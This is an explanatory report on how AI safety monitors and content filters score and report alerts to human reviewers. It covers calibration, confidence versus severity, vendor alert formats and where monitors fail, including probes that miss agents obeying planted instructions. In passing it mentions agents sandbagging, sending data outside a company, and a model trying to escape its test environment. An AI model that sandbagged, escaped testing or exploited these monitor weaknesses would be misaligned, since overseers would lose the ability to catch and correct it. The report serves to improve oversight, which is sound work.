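# Standardizing How Automated Safety Monitors Report Alerts to Human Reviewers

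## What does an AI monitor's alert tell a human reviewer?

An AI monitor is an automated system that checks what another AI system writes or does. Some monitors check chatbot conversations, and others check agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own by running code, editing files and sending messages. When a monitor flags something, it sends a short record called an alert to a reviewer, the person who decides what to do about it. The alert might contain a probability, a word such as "critical", the name of a suspected problem, or some mixture of these. The reviewer starts from the alert because the full log is too long to read.

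*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on other AI models to do much of the reading, and warned that those models may have made errors its staff had not caught.

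### From a log to an alert

A monitor can read the text an agent produces, its tool calls (the commands it uses to run a program, change a file or contact a server), and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that developers now commonly use a large language model as the monitor and give it the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. These inputs limit what an alert can establish. If an agent uploads a spreadsheet to an outside server, the tool call shows the upload and its destination, but the reasoning may be the only place that shows whether the agent had identified the contents as customer data.

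Monitors commonly reduce all this to a score between 0 and 1 for each action, which a person can sort, and flag every action at or above a cut-off. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran a classifier called Jev over 220,297 tool calls from real agents and flagged the 3,814 (1.73%) that scored 0.5 or higher. Another 3,014 calls scored between 0.45 and 0.50, so lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would have produced nearly 80% more alerts from the same calls. Some of the hazards Olickel lists also have a type, such as "credential exposure" (a password or key ending up where it should not be) or "scope escape". One entry reads "scope escape, 0.82". Olickel found Jev useful for classifying tool calls but would not trust it to secure an agent.

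An alert may also include a priority score, which is different from a probability, though both may reach the reviewer as a bare number. For example, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude can assess its own conversations, with each assessment including a kind of harm and a priority score for human review.

Companies also run monitors in series. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. The first layer consists of activation probes, simple classifiers that run on a model's internal numerical states. After it come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

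### What the reviewer can do

A reviewer who receives an alert can dismiss it, investigate further, stop the agent, or escalate to someone with more authority or expertise, and each choice has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a monitor the company offers to software developers, says that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent did anything wrong. The monitor can stop a conversation on its own, but developers have no general way to resume one, so a mistaken stop can lose the work in progress. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may be complete before the flag appears, and stopping the agent will not reverse it. OpenAI advises having the person responsible for the task compare the agent's actions with the intended work and check any changes already made.

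To choose among these responses the reviewer needs several separate facts:

- **Confidence** is the stated probability that the flagged problem is real. It bears on whether to dismiss or investigate.
- **Severity** is how much harm the problem would do if it is real. It bears on who else has to know.
- **Urgency** is how soon someone must act for the action to help. It decides whether to stop the agent now and ask questions afterwards.
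- **Type of problem** is what may have gone wrong, and so where to look.

Emergency managers adopted nearly the same division long before it was needed for AI. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a standard format for public warnings about all kinds of hazards, has separate fields for urgency (the time available to prepare), severity (the intensity of the impact) and certainty (confidence in the observation or prediction), as well as a description of the event.

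Separate fields for likelihood and harm can still overlap in meaning, however. *CAP Alert Elements*, the World Meteorological Organization's guide to the format, defines the certainty value "possible" as a probability below 50%. It also explains the severity value "moderate" as a "possible threat to life or property". The severity scale therefore uses a word for likelihood, although the standard's designers meant to keep the two separate.

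### Two alerts

A pair of invented alerts makes the differences easier to see. Both concern an agent at work inside a company.

| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of problem | The agent ignored a formatting instruction | The agent sent customer records outside the company |
| Confidence | 95% | 8% |
| Severity | Low | Critical |
| Urgency | Before someone uses the document | Immediate, if the agent is still running |

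Suppose alert A reports a 0.95 probability of a formatting error and alert B a 0.08 probability of a leak of customer records, but the reviewer sees only the two numbers. Sorting by number puts A first, and on a busy day the reviewer may never reach B. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove B before anyone saw it. Yet if the reviewer multiplies the probability of each harm by its size, as is usual, B should come first once the leak is about twelve times as bad as the formatting error (0.95 divided by 0.08 is 11.9), and a leak of customer records is surely worse than that. Because nothing marks "0.08" as a probability, a reviewer could also mistake it for a severity score and conclude that the monitor found something trivial.

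Suppose the reviewer sees only "low" and "critical". The order is better, but the reviewer can't tell that B is probably a false alarm. Someone who reads "critical" as "confirmed" may shut down the agent, call in the security team and start drafting a notice to customers, even though there is a 92% chance that there was no leak. If each such alert independently has an 8% chance of being real, there is a 37% chance that the first twelve are all false, and twelve false alarms in a row are enough to teach a sensible person to ignore the next one. The fault in A is almost certain, but "low" is easy to read as "probably nothing". A run of such alerts would point to a badly written instruction that someone could correct in a few minutes.

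Urgency is independent of severity and confidence. If B's transfer is still under way, stopping the agent within a minute might save most of the records. If it finished yesterday, severity and confidence are the same, but it is now more useful for the reviewer to find out who received the file. A can also be urgent if the badly formatted document goes to a client in ten minutes.

### Whether the number can bear the weight

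All of this assumes that the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches observed frequency. For example, about 8% of the alerts it marks 8% should turn out to be real. Nobody can judge this from a single alert. If B proves to be a real leak, 8% may still have been a reasonable estimate. To check calibration, someone has to collect a few hundred alerts with similar probabilities, find out what happened in each case, and count how many were real.

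A score between 0 and 1 may not be a calibrated probability. Jev gave 74,009 of Olickel's tool calls a score between 0.15 and 0.20. If those scores were calibrated probabilities of danger, between 11,000 and 15,000 of the calls would have been dangerous, about three or four times as many as Jev flagged in total. Calibration is also not enough. If 1% of a company's actions were harmful, a monitor that gave every action a 1% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help reviewers tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

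The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, in which the problem is present. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases in which the problem is present, and it depends heavily on the base rate. Reviewers experience PPV directly, as the share of their alerts that were worth opening.

Hall and Thompson's results supply realistic figures for an example. They tested AI auditors on transcripts of agents that were sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below their ability. The strongest auditors caught around 80% of the sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that they also flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts. Take 10,000 transcripts with a base rate of 1%. The auditor flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. That makes 575 alerts, of which 80 are real, for a PPV of 14%. In general:

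PPV = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same auditor, PPV rises to 64% at a base rate of 10% and falls to 1.6% at a base rate of 0.1%. At the lower base rate, the reviewer opens more than 60 alerts for each real one because real problems are rarer, not because the auditor is worse.

Serious problems may be even rarer in live use. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. These alert counts do not give a base rate, and a monitor can miss cases. If the true rate were one in 10,000, about one in 600 alerts from an auditor with Hall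 and Thompson's figures would be a real case. One way to reduce false alerts is to pass cases through several monitors before a person sees them.

PPV and confidence are easy to mix up. A monitor assigns a confidence to each alert, whereas PPV is the share of alerts in a group that prove real. If the monitor is calibrated, the average confidence across a large batch of alerts is close to the batch's PPV. If a team's alerts average 60% confidence but only 14% prove real, the monitor's confidence scores are too high.

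### Whether two reviewers would do the same thing

An alert format can also fail because people read it differently. One reviewer takes "critical" as an order to escalate, and a colleague takes it as a reason to look more closely. The obvious measure is how often the two make the same decision, but that figure flatters them when most alerts are harmless, since they will agree on the harmless ones almost regardless. Kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level:

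kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 alerts and each escalates 10, with 5 in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither escalated, so observed agreement is 90%. If each had instead picked 10 alerts at random, both would escalate a given alert with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass over it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is much lower than the observed agreement, and it is the fairer figure because each reviewer passed over half of the alerts the other escalated.

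*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a comparable example from medicine. Two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart recordings into normal and abnormal and agree on 17 of them, or 85%. Their raw agreement is lower than the reviewers' 90%, but their kappa is 0.69. They call recordings abnormal far more often (30% and 45% of the time), so they would have agreed by chance on only about half.

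The result depends on how chance agreement is defined. The calculation above uses Cohen's kappa, which bases chance agreement on each reviewer's own rate of positive calls. Another version, set out by Vanbelle and colleagues, assumes 50% agreement by chance, and the two reviewers would score 0.80 under it on the same decisions. Kappas from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same definition of chance, and even then the share of positive cases affects them.

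Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so checking their decisions requires evidence that doesn't come from the reviewers or the monitor. For alert B, the company's network logs might be enough. Sandbagging is harder to check because researchers mostly know which transcripts contain it from having told the model to sabotage the task, and live traffic has no such labels.

Radiologists have worked on a similar problem for much longer. A radiologist studies an image and reports any suspicion to another doctor, who must decide whether to do nothing, look again in six months, or order a biopsy. Radiologists have reported their level of suspicion in standard categories since the 1990s, beginning with a breast imaging system called BI-RADS. For many suspicious findings, a biopsy later shows whether the patient had cancer.

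## What do deployed AI monitors report today?

Each AI company defines its own alerts, and several publish the format so that developers can write programs to receive the alerts. Some come from monitors that check agents, and others from content filters, which check text and images for harmful material such as threats or hate speech. A content filter sends its ratings to the developer's software, which may block the material, ignore it or pass it to a reviewer.

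### Agent alerts name a problem but do not grade it

When OpenAI's misalignment monitor flags an agent's work, OpenAI can notify the customer through a webhook, an automated message from one company's server to another's. The message includes an alert ID but not the details, which the customer's software has to fetch using the ID. Reviewers can't see those details until someone has built software to fetch them.

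OpenAI's *Safety*, the reference page for the alert, lists ten fields. Six are housekeeping, such as the time, the model's name and the IDs needed to find the flagged work. The other four are what a reviewer would read:

- **Error type** takes one of four values: potentially unintended data transfer, potentially unintended data access, potentially unintended destructive activity, or other.
- **Reason** is a short description derived from the error type. It is empty for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their data.
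- **Request paused** is true if OpenAI succeeded in registering a block on the request.
- **Detailed explanation** is optional text that a model generates. OpenAI makes it available for a limited time, for some alerts from customers with zero data retention.

None of the ten fields records confidence, severity or urgency. Every named error type includes the word "potentially", so the word can't help a reviewer tell a doubtful alert from a solid one. The reason adds little to the error type. In the sample alert in OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, both are "potentially unintended data access."

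Alert B from the previous section, which has an 8% chance of being a critical leak of customer records, would be labeled a potentially unintended data transfer. An alert about an agent emailing the lunch menu to the wrong address would get the same label. OpenAI grades severity on a four-level scale for its own staff's coding agents, but customers' alerts have no such grade.

The "request paused" field is the closest thing to an urgency rating, but it is easy to misread. OpenAI warns that "true" does not confirm that the agent stopped. A "false" value does not make an alert less serious, because OpenAI cannot automatically stop some of the requests it monitors. If two alerts are otherwise identical, a reviewer should probably open the "false" one first.

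The person using the agent may learn more than the person who receives the company's alerts. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, users whose chat has paused can open the findings and read a full explanation. Where the product offers the option, they can let the agent continue if they are satisfied, and OpenAI advises leaving the task stopped if they are unsure. In some cases, such as on a phone or with zero data retention, OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation and the chat can't resume. The user can then review only the work the agent has finished.

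Microsoft offers a simpler check for agents, described in *Task adherence*. It compares an agent's planned tool call with the user's request, then returns a yes/no field called `taskRiskDetected` and a written reason if the answer is yes. In one example, a customer asks how much data they have used this month and the agent prepares to change their data plan. In another, a user asks for a new project proposal and the agent tries to share it outside the company. The reason for the second alert is "Agent attempts to share a document externally without user request or confirmation."

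That sentence is more useful to a reviewer than OpenAI's description of a category, because it identifies the specific act. Microsoft's check can also run before the tool call, so the developer's software can hold the action while a person decides. But a "true" value in `taskRiskDetected` means only that the check found a mismatch. The ignored formatting instruction in alert A and the leaked customer records in alert B could both produce "true", so a program that sorted alerts by this field could not prioritize the leak.

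When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request to Claude, Anthropic sends the developer the policy area involved, such as "cyber", and a short explanation for people to read. In the sample response, the explanation is that Anthropic declined the request because it could enable cyber harm. The sample includes no confidence or severity rating. Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation but not to have software extract information from it, because the wording may change. Software that tried to infer severity from the explanation could therefore break.

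In Anthropic's hosted agent product, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle before a person sees the refusal. Anthropic's own tests follow a similar order. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape its testing environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If it detects either, the system blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Enterprise customers can also get transcripts and tool calls through Anthropic's Compliance API and feed them to an outside security tool, which then determines the format of any alert.

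### Content filters grade confidence, severity or both

Google comes closest to giving reviewers separate confidence and severity scores, though it rates generated text and not agents' actions. Its guide for business customers, *Safety and content filters*, describes one score for the probability that a response is harmful and another for how harmful it might be. Each rating has six fields: the type of harm, whether the filter blocked the response, and a number and a word for each score. The words for both scores are negligible, low, medium and high.

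In Google's sample output, a response rated for dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium). A reviewer can quickly see from these scores that the filter rates moderate harm as almost certain.

The verbal labels are less precise than they seem. In Google's examples, "medium" describes both a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31. Google also describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, but some scores in its samples have eight, so reviewers would do well to ignore the digits after the first decimal place.

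Not all Google customers see or use both scores. When developers set the filter through code, the default blocking method considers both probability and severity. By Google's wording, a "high" score on either is enough to block a response at the loosest threshold. The web console uses only probability, so a response with a low probability of very severe harm could be blocked by a filter set in code but allowed by the equivalent setting in the console. On recent models the filter is off by default, and customers who leave it off get no ratings.

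Google's other interface, the Gemini API, blocks content based only on the probability that it is unsafe, not on its severity. Google's *Safety settings* explains the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might think the second is more severe. Google (2025) also warns of this difference in the code of one of its software libraries, next to the definition of the probability field. When a request fails the filter, the developer gets an error code and a short message instead of that field.

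OpenAI's free filter for text and images also reports only confidence. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists 13 types of harmful content. For each type, the filter gives a yes/no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the material belongs to that type. A frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the filter flags it only for violence.

There is no severity score, but some of the worse harms have their own types, such as "violence/graphic" and "harassment/threatening". Where a harm has both a general type and a more severe one, the reviewer gets two rough levels of severity. Within a type, a higher score still means greater confidence, so a picture of a punch could score 0.99 for violence.

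The cut-offs are also hard to guess. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks what to do about an image that the filter flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. The war film's score of 0.38 for graphic violence did not produce a flag. The cut-offs apparently differ between types, so a reviewer who sees only a score can't tell whether it is above the cut-off.

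Microsoft's content filter reports severity without confidence. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines a scale from 0 to 7 by the severity of the consequences of showing the material. On the violence scale, the example for level 0 is about toy water guns, the example for level 3 is a remark that some people need a slap, and the example for level 7 is a bomb threat against a hospital. Developers can ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which is the only one available for images. A reviewer who sees a 6 learns how bad the material would be if the filter is right, but can't tell whether the filter rated 6 as nearly certain or only slightly more likely than 0.

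Microsoft lists task adherence among these types of harm and says that every type comes with a severity level. But its documented response for the agent check contains only the yes/no answer and the reason, not a severity level.

### When "severity" means confidence

A Microsoft customer may also receive alerts from Defender for Cloud, which watches for attacks on a company's computing systems, including its AI models and agents. These alerts have a severity too, but it is defined very differently. According to Microsoft's *Understand security alerts*, severity depends on Defender's confidence in the finding or the analysis behind it, and its confidence that someone acted with malicious intent. "High" means a high probability that an attacker has compromised the system.

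Under that definition, alert B's 8% would suggest low severity, however many customer records were involved. Microsoft's *Manage and respond to security alerts* tells reviewers to deal with higher-severity alerts first. The label is therefore called severity but measures confidence, and reviewers are told to use it as a measure of urgency.

Microsoft's severity labels don't follow its definition very closely. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* gives one severity for each type of alert. An attempted jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a model past its safeguards) is "medium" whether the filter blocked it or detected it and let it through, even if the reason for letting it through was low confidence. Access through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, is "high", although Microsoft acknowledges that people have legitimate reasons to use it. An alert that an AI application tried to use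 a tool in an unexpected way is "low".

Some of these labels may reflect both how sure Defender is and how much harm an attack could do, and a reviewer can't distinguish the two from the label alone. Microsoft's *Alerts schemas* includes separate fields for a confidence level and a numerical confidence score in security alerts, but both are optional.

### The formats compared

The table shows which of the four facts each format gives a reviewer.

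| Format | Type of problem | Confidence | Severity | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent alert | Four types | No | No | No, but shows whether OpenAI registered a block |
| Microsoft, task adherence | Only in the written reason | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, refusal details | Policy area | None in the sample | None in the sample | None in the sample |
| Google, business platform | Four types | Number and word | Number and word | No, but shows whether the filter blocked the response |
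| Google, Gemini API | Five types | Word | No | No |
| OpenAI, moderation | 13 types | Number | Only through types such as "violence/graphic" | No |
| Microsoft, content filter | Four graded types | No | Number from 0 to 7 | No |
| Microsoft, Defender alerts for AI | Named attack and the attacker's aim | Part of the severity label | Label defined by confidence | Severity label sets the order of response |

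The word "high" has at least three meanings here. In a Google probability rating, it means harm is likely. In a Google severity rating, or one from Microsoft's content filter, it means the harm is great. In Defender, it means an attack has probably succeeded.

"High" has a different meaning as a filter setting, where it makes the filter act only on material rated high. Microsoft describes these settings inconsistently. Its *Content filter severity levels* calls "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, although lower settings flag more material. Its *Enum "AOAI Policy Harms Severity"* correctly calls "low" the strictest. A developer who followed the first description and chose "high" for safety would get the weakest setting other than turning the filter off.

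A score of 0 can also be misleading. One Google software kit works with both of the company's interfaces and uses the same rating format for each. The Gemini API does not supply a severity score or a numerical probability score, so the kit fills both fields with 0. A separate field marks the severity level as unsupported, but a dashboard that displayed only the numbers would make every response look harmless.

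OpenAI's moderation filter can mislead reviewers in a similar way, because it can check images for only some of its 13 types of harmful content. If a developer submits an image without text, the filter returns 0 for hate and harassment, even though it hasn't checked for them. A reviewer could mistake that zero for a clean result. OpenAI also supplies a field listing which inputs each score applies to, and an alert would need to include it for the reviewer to tell whether a zero means the image was clean or wasn't checked.

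### Putting different alerts in one queue

A company that uses several monitors will probably want one list of alerts for its reviewers, which requires converting these formats into a common one. *OpenAI moderation*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for a tool that does this, shows how the meaning of a score can change in the conversion. The tool outputs a pass/fail result, an overall score and a breakdown by type. For OpenAI's filter, the overall score is the highest score among the 13 types. The documentation uses "probability" for what OpenAI calls confidence, with the note "higher = riskier".

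A reviewer working down a list sorted by overall score would therefore see text that the filter rates 90% likely to contain advice on shoplifting before text that it rates 60% likely to contain a violent threat. The breakdown by type would still show what each score was about. Adding Microsoft's filter to the same list would make the problem worse, because its scores measure severity. Dividing them by 7 would put them on the same 0-to-1 scale as OpenAI's, but the two sets of scores would still measure different things.

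The Common Alerting Protocol, which emergency managers use, avoids this with separate fields. A shared format for AI alerts could do the same, but a tool that converts alerts to that format can't fill in a fact that the original monitor never reported. It would have to mark the field as missing rather than enter a zero.

Even a field labelled "probability" may not contain a probability. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on a DeepLearning.AI forum, quotes an older version of OpenAI's documentation warning that the moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's current guide no longer includes that sentence but still describes the scores as confidence. It also says that developers may need to recalibrate rules based on the scores when OpenAI updates the model.

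## Do monitor scores track likelihood, severity or neither?

A monitor's score usually measures how strongly a model favours one answer over another. Sorting alerts by score tends to put real problems nearer the top, so the score tracks likelihood to some extent, but it is a poor guide to severity. The score can be read as a probability only after someone has compared it with outcomes in the setting where the monitor runs.

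### Where a score comes from

Many monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to read a message and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Before a model writes a word, it computes a number called a logit for every word it might write, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn two of these logits into a score:

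score = e^(logit of "unsafe") ÷ (e^(logit of "unsafe") + e^(logit of "safe"))

If the logit of "unsafe" is 3 higher than the logit of "safe", the score is 0.95. That is the probability that the model will write "unsafe", assuming it writes one of the two words. Training pushes the score towards 1 on examples that someone labelled unsafe and towards 0 on the others, so the score depends on the labeller's policy and the mix of examples.

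The score for a reply can also depend on how harmful the request was. Liu and colleagues asked guards to judge replies that consisted of a single space, which can't harm anyone. Meta's Llama Guard 3 gave these replies an average 63% probability of being safe after harmless requests, but only 16% after harmful ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in a newer guard, Qwen3Guard. Its average probability of "unsafe" was 39 percentage points higher when the same safe reply followed a harmful request instead of a harmless one. The scores of two guards that use separate prompts for judging requests and replies barely changed. A high score on a reply may therefore mean only that the user asked for something harmful.

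A developer can instead ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes one method in which a model reads the record of an agent's work, judges whether the agent succeeded, and states the probability that its judgment is right. This is the only choice when a developer can't see the model's token probabilities. OpenAI hides them for gpt-5.4-mini, so *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) could record only that model's verdict and stated confidence.

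The number a monitor writes may not match observed frequency, and its meaning depends on the question the monitor is asked. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict an agent's unethical act from its earlier steps. It defines a rating from 0 to 5 as the likelihood that the steps will lead to such an act. But it describes its human raters' scale as running from ethical to most unethical, which sounds more like severity. An agent that is almost certain to pad an expense claim by five dollars would rate high for likelihood and low for severity.

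A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and scores the property its developer trained it to predict. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited probes for four properties: whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse, whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output, and whether an agent would fail its task. A score of 0.9 from the high-stakes probe would suggest that a lot is at stake, but not that anything has gone wrong.

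### Confidence against severity

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the probability a guard model assigns to "unsafe" rises with severity. It defines severity scales for 11 harmful topics, including weapons, self-harm and privacy invasion, from level 0 (safe) to level 4 (most severe). The level depends on seven considerations, such as whether a response discusses a harmful act or explains how to do it, and whether the act affects one person or a group. For privacy invasion, discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and instructions someone could act on immediately are level 4.

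The test set contains 988 responses. Models rewrote harmful responses to fit each level, and human annotators checked the results. Six annotators also labelled a sample of 200 responses, with at least three annotators per response. Their kappa was 0.53, so they often disagreed about the level even with a written scale.

The table shows the percentage of responses at each level that four of the models flagged as unsafe.

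| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

Severity clearly affects whether a guard flags a response. Some of the misses at level 1 may reflect different policies, since Yin and colleagues suspect that other guards' policies treat such responses as safe. Flag rates differ little between levels 3 and 4, and three of the four models flagged a slightly smaller share of responses at level 4, the most severe.

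Among flagged responses, the probability is a much weaker indicator of severity. Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard gave "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 at every severity level. These averages presumably exclude the responses that the guards missed, since Llama Guard 3 missed about 90% of level 1 responses and could not have averaged that high across all of them. For Llama Guard 3 and another guard, MD-Judge, the average did not rise consistently with severity. Yin and colleagues conclude that the probability is only weakly correlated with severity.

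They also checked whether the probabilities ranked responses to the same query by severity, using 279 queries with more than one response. The order was wrong for 56 queries with Llama Guard 3 (20%), 70 with MD-Judge (25%) and 80 with BingoGuard (29%). Random scores would put even two responses in the wrong order half the time, so the probabilities contain some information about severity. But a reviewer who used them to open the worst response first would often open the wrong one.

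BingoGuard can also report a severity level as a separate output, and it does this much better than GPT-4o. Its F1 score for severity levels, which penalises both missed cases and false ones, was 78 out of 100, compared with 44 for GPT-4o without examples and 54 with five. But BingoGuard's probability of "unsafe" produced the most ordering errors of the three guards, so its confidence score is a poor substitute for its severity level.

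### Does 90% confidence mean 90% correct?

Liu and colleagues' 2024 study was an early broad test of calibration in guard models, covering 9 guards and 12 datasets. Their main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

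calibration error = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It is 65% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 points.

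WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on users' requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on models' replies, at 11.4%. Several guards were overconfident, with most of their verdicts at 90% to 100% confidence. Error also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another, so a company that chose it based on the first result could see a much higher error on its own data.

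Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues averaged calibration error over seven benchmarks and found 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for its successor Llama Guard 4, and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard they tested. Their own guard, which compares how well the text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" instead of predicting one word, had the lowest error, at 8.8%. That is only slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's, and the new guard's error still reached 16% on one benchmark.

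A low average calibration error can also hide the mistakes that matter to reviewers. Hu tested models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Of the five models he ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and its calibration error was 3% on harmful items but 73% on harmless ones. Reviewers see only what a monitor flags, so they need to know whether its confidence matches its accuracy on those alerts. An average that includes thousands of correct "safe" verdicts can be low even if the monitor's confidence in its alerts is far too high.

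Hu also compared two kinds of confidence, token probabilities and a number from 1 to 10 that the model wrote, in the same six older open-weight general-purpose models. The written number was better calibrated for every model, but token probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A developer might reasonably use token probabilities to sort the queue and the written number as a starting point for the confidence shown on the alert.

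### What temperature scaling can fix

Temperature scaling is a simple way to partly correct overconfidence. A developer divides the logits by a number, the temperature, before converting them to a score. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, so with a temperature of 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82. The developer picks the temperature that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled cases.

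All six of Hu's general-purpose models needed temperatures well above 1, from 2.7 to 9.0, and temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.68. Scaling doesn't change the order of the cases or any of the verdicts, so it cannot help a monitor catch a problem it missed.

It also needs labelled cases that resemble the ones the monitor will see. Hu chose the temperature on one half of his items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues ran a harder and more realistic test, choosing a temperature on one dataset and applying it to the rest. The original Llama Guard's average error on replies fell only from 22.7% to 19.4%, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A temperature that a vendor chose on public benchmarks might make a customer's scores worse.

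### Asking a model to rate severity

If confidence is a poor guide to severity, a monitor can use a model to rate severity separately. Models seem better at judging which of two harms is worse than at scoring either one. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, a model ranked items by harm in roughly the same order as three experts (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be identical order), but its harm scores were about 18 points higher than theirs. A rule such as "escalate anything above 60" would therefore escalate more items using the model's scores than using the experts' scores.

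Human raters can also agree on the order of harms but not on the scores. The four raters in *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, ranked categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, but their median ratings of how harmful the prompts were ranged from 2 to 4. *SHARP* (2026), however, reports that different models agree only moderately even on how to rank prompts by severity.

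The way someone writes up a problem can change its rating. Security teams grade software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Narratives Mislead* (2026) describes a model that scored one flaw 6.1 when it read the bug report as a story. The model had assumed that the flaw would let an attacker take over an account, which the reporter never claimed. When the input separated the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the same model scored the flaw 4.2, closer to the official rating. An AI monitor that reads an agent's long narrative of its own work could make a similar mistake.

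Raters also need to agree on what counts as harm. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two people judged medical models' answers to prompts in Hausa and other languages. They agreed on whether an answer was harmful 82.8% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.22, partly because one rating was much more common than the other, which lowers kappa. The raters also defined harm differently. When a model answered an emergency question with gibberish, one rater saw no harmful content, while the other counted the failure to give urgent advice as a harm. Raters using a severity scale for agents would likewise have to decide whether silently skipping a safety check counts as harm.

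A model may not follow definitions even when they are clear. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models separate criteria for harmful intent and for usable instructions. When a text met one criterion but not the other, the models often gave the same answer for both. Separate intent and severity fields in an alert might therefore both reflect a single overall impression.

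Averaging several ratings can make them more stable without making them much more accurate. *UtilityBench* (2026) found that rankings of harm became more stable as researchers combined more judgments, from people or from models. But *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) found that models scoring software flaws made many of the same mistakes, so combining their scores improved accuracy only slightly.

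### From a score to an alarm

Researchers often judge a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Alerts depend on a cut-off score, which AUROC doesn't take into account.

In an October 2026 paper, Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The probe had a high AUROC of 0.92. But at a cut-off meant to raise false alarms on no more than 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once, and the study's main probe detected two. The bad cases generally scored higher than the good ones, but not higher than the highest-scoring good ones.

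Cut-offs can also let through too many false alarms. Gao set other cut-offs to allow a false alarm rate of no more than 10%, but on new cases two of the monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The harmless cases he had used to set the cut-offs evidently differed from the new ones.

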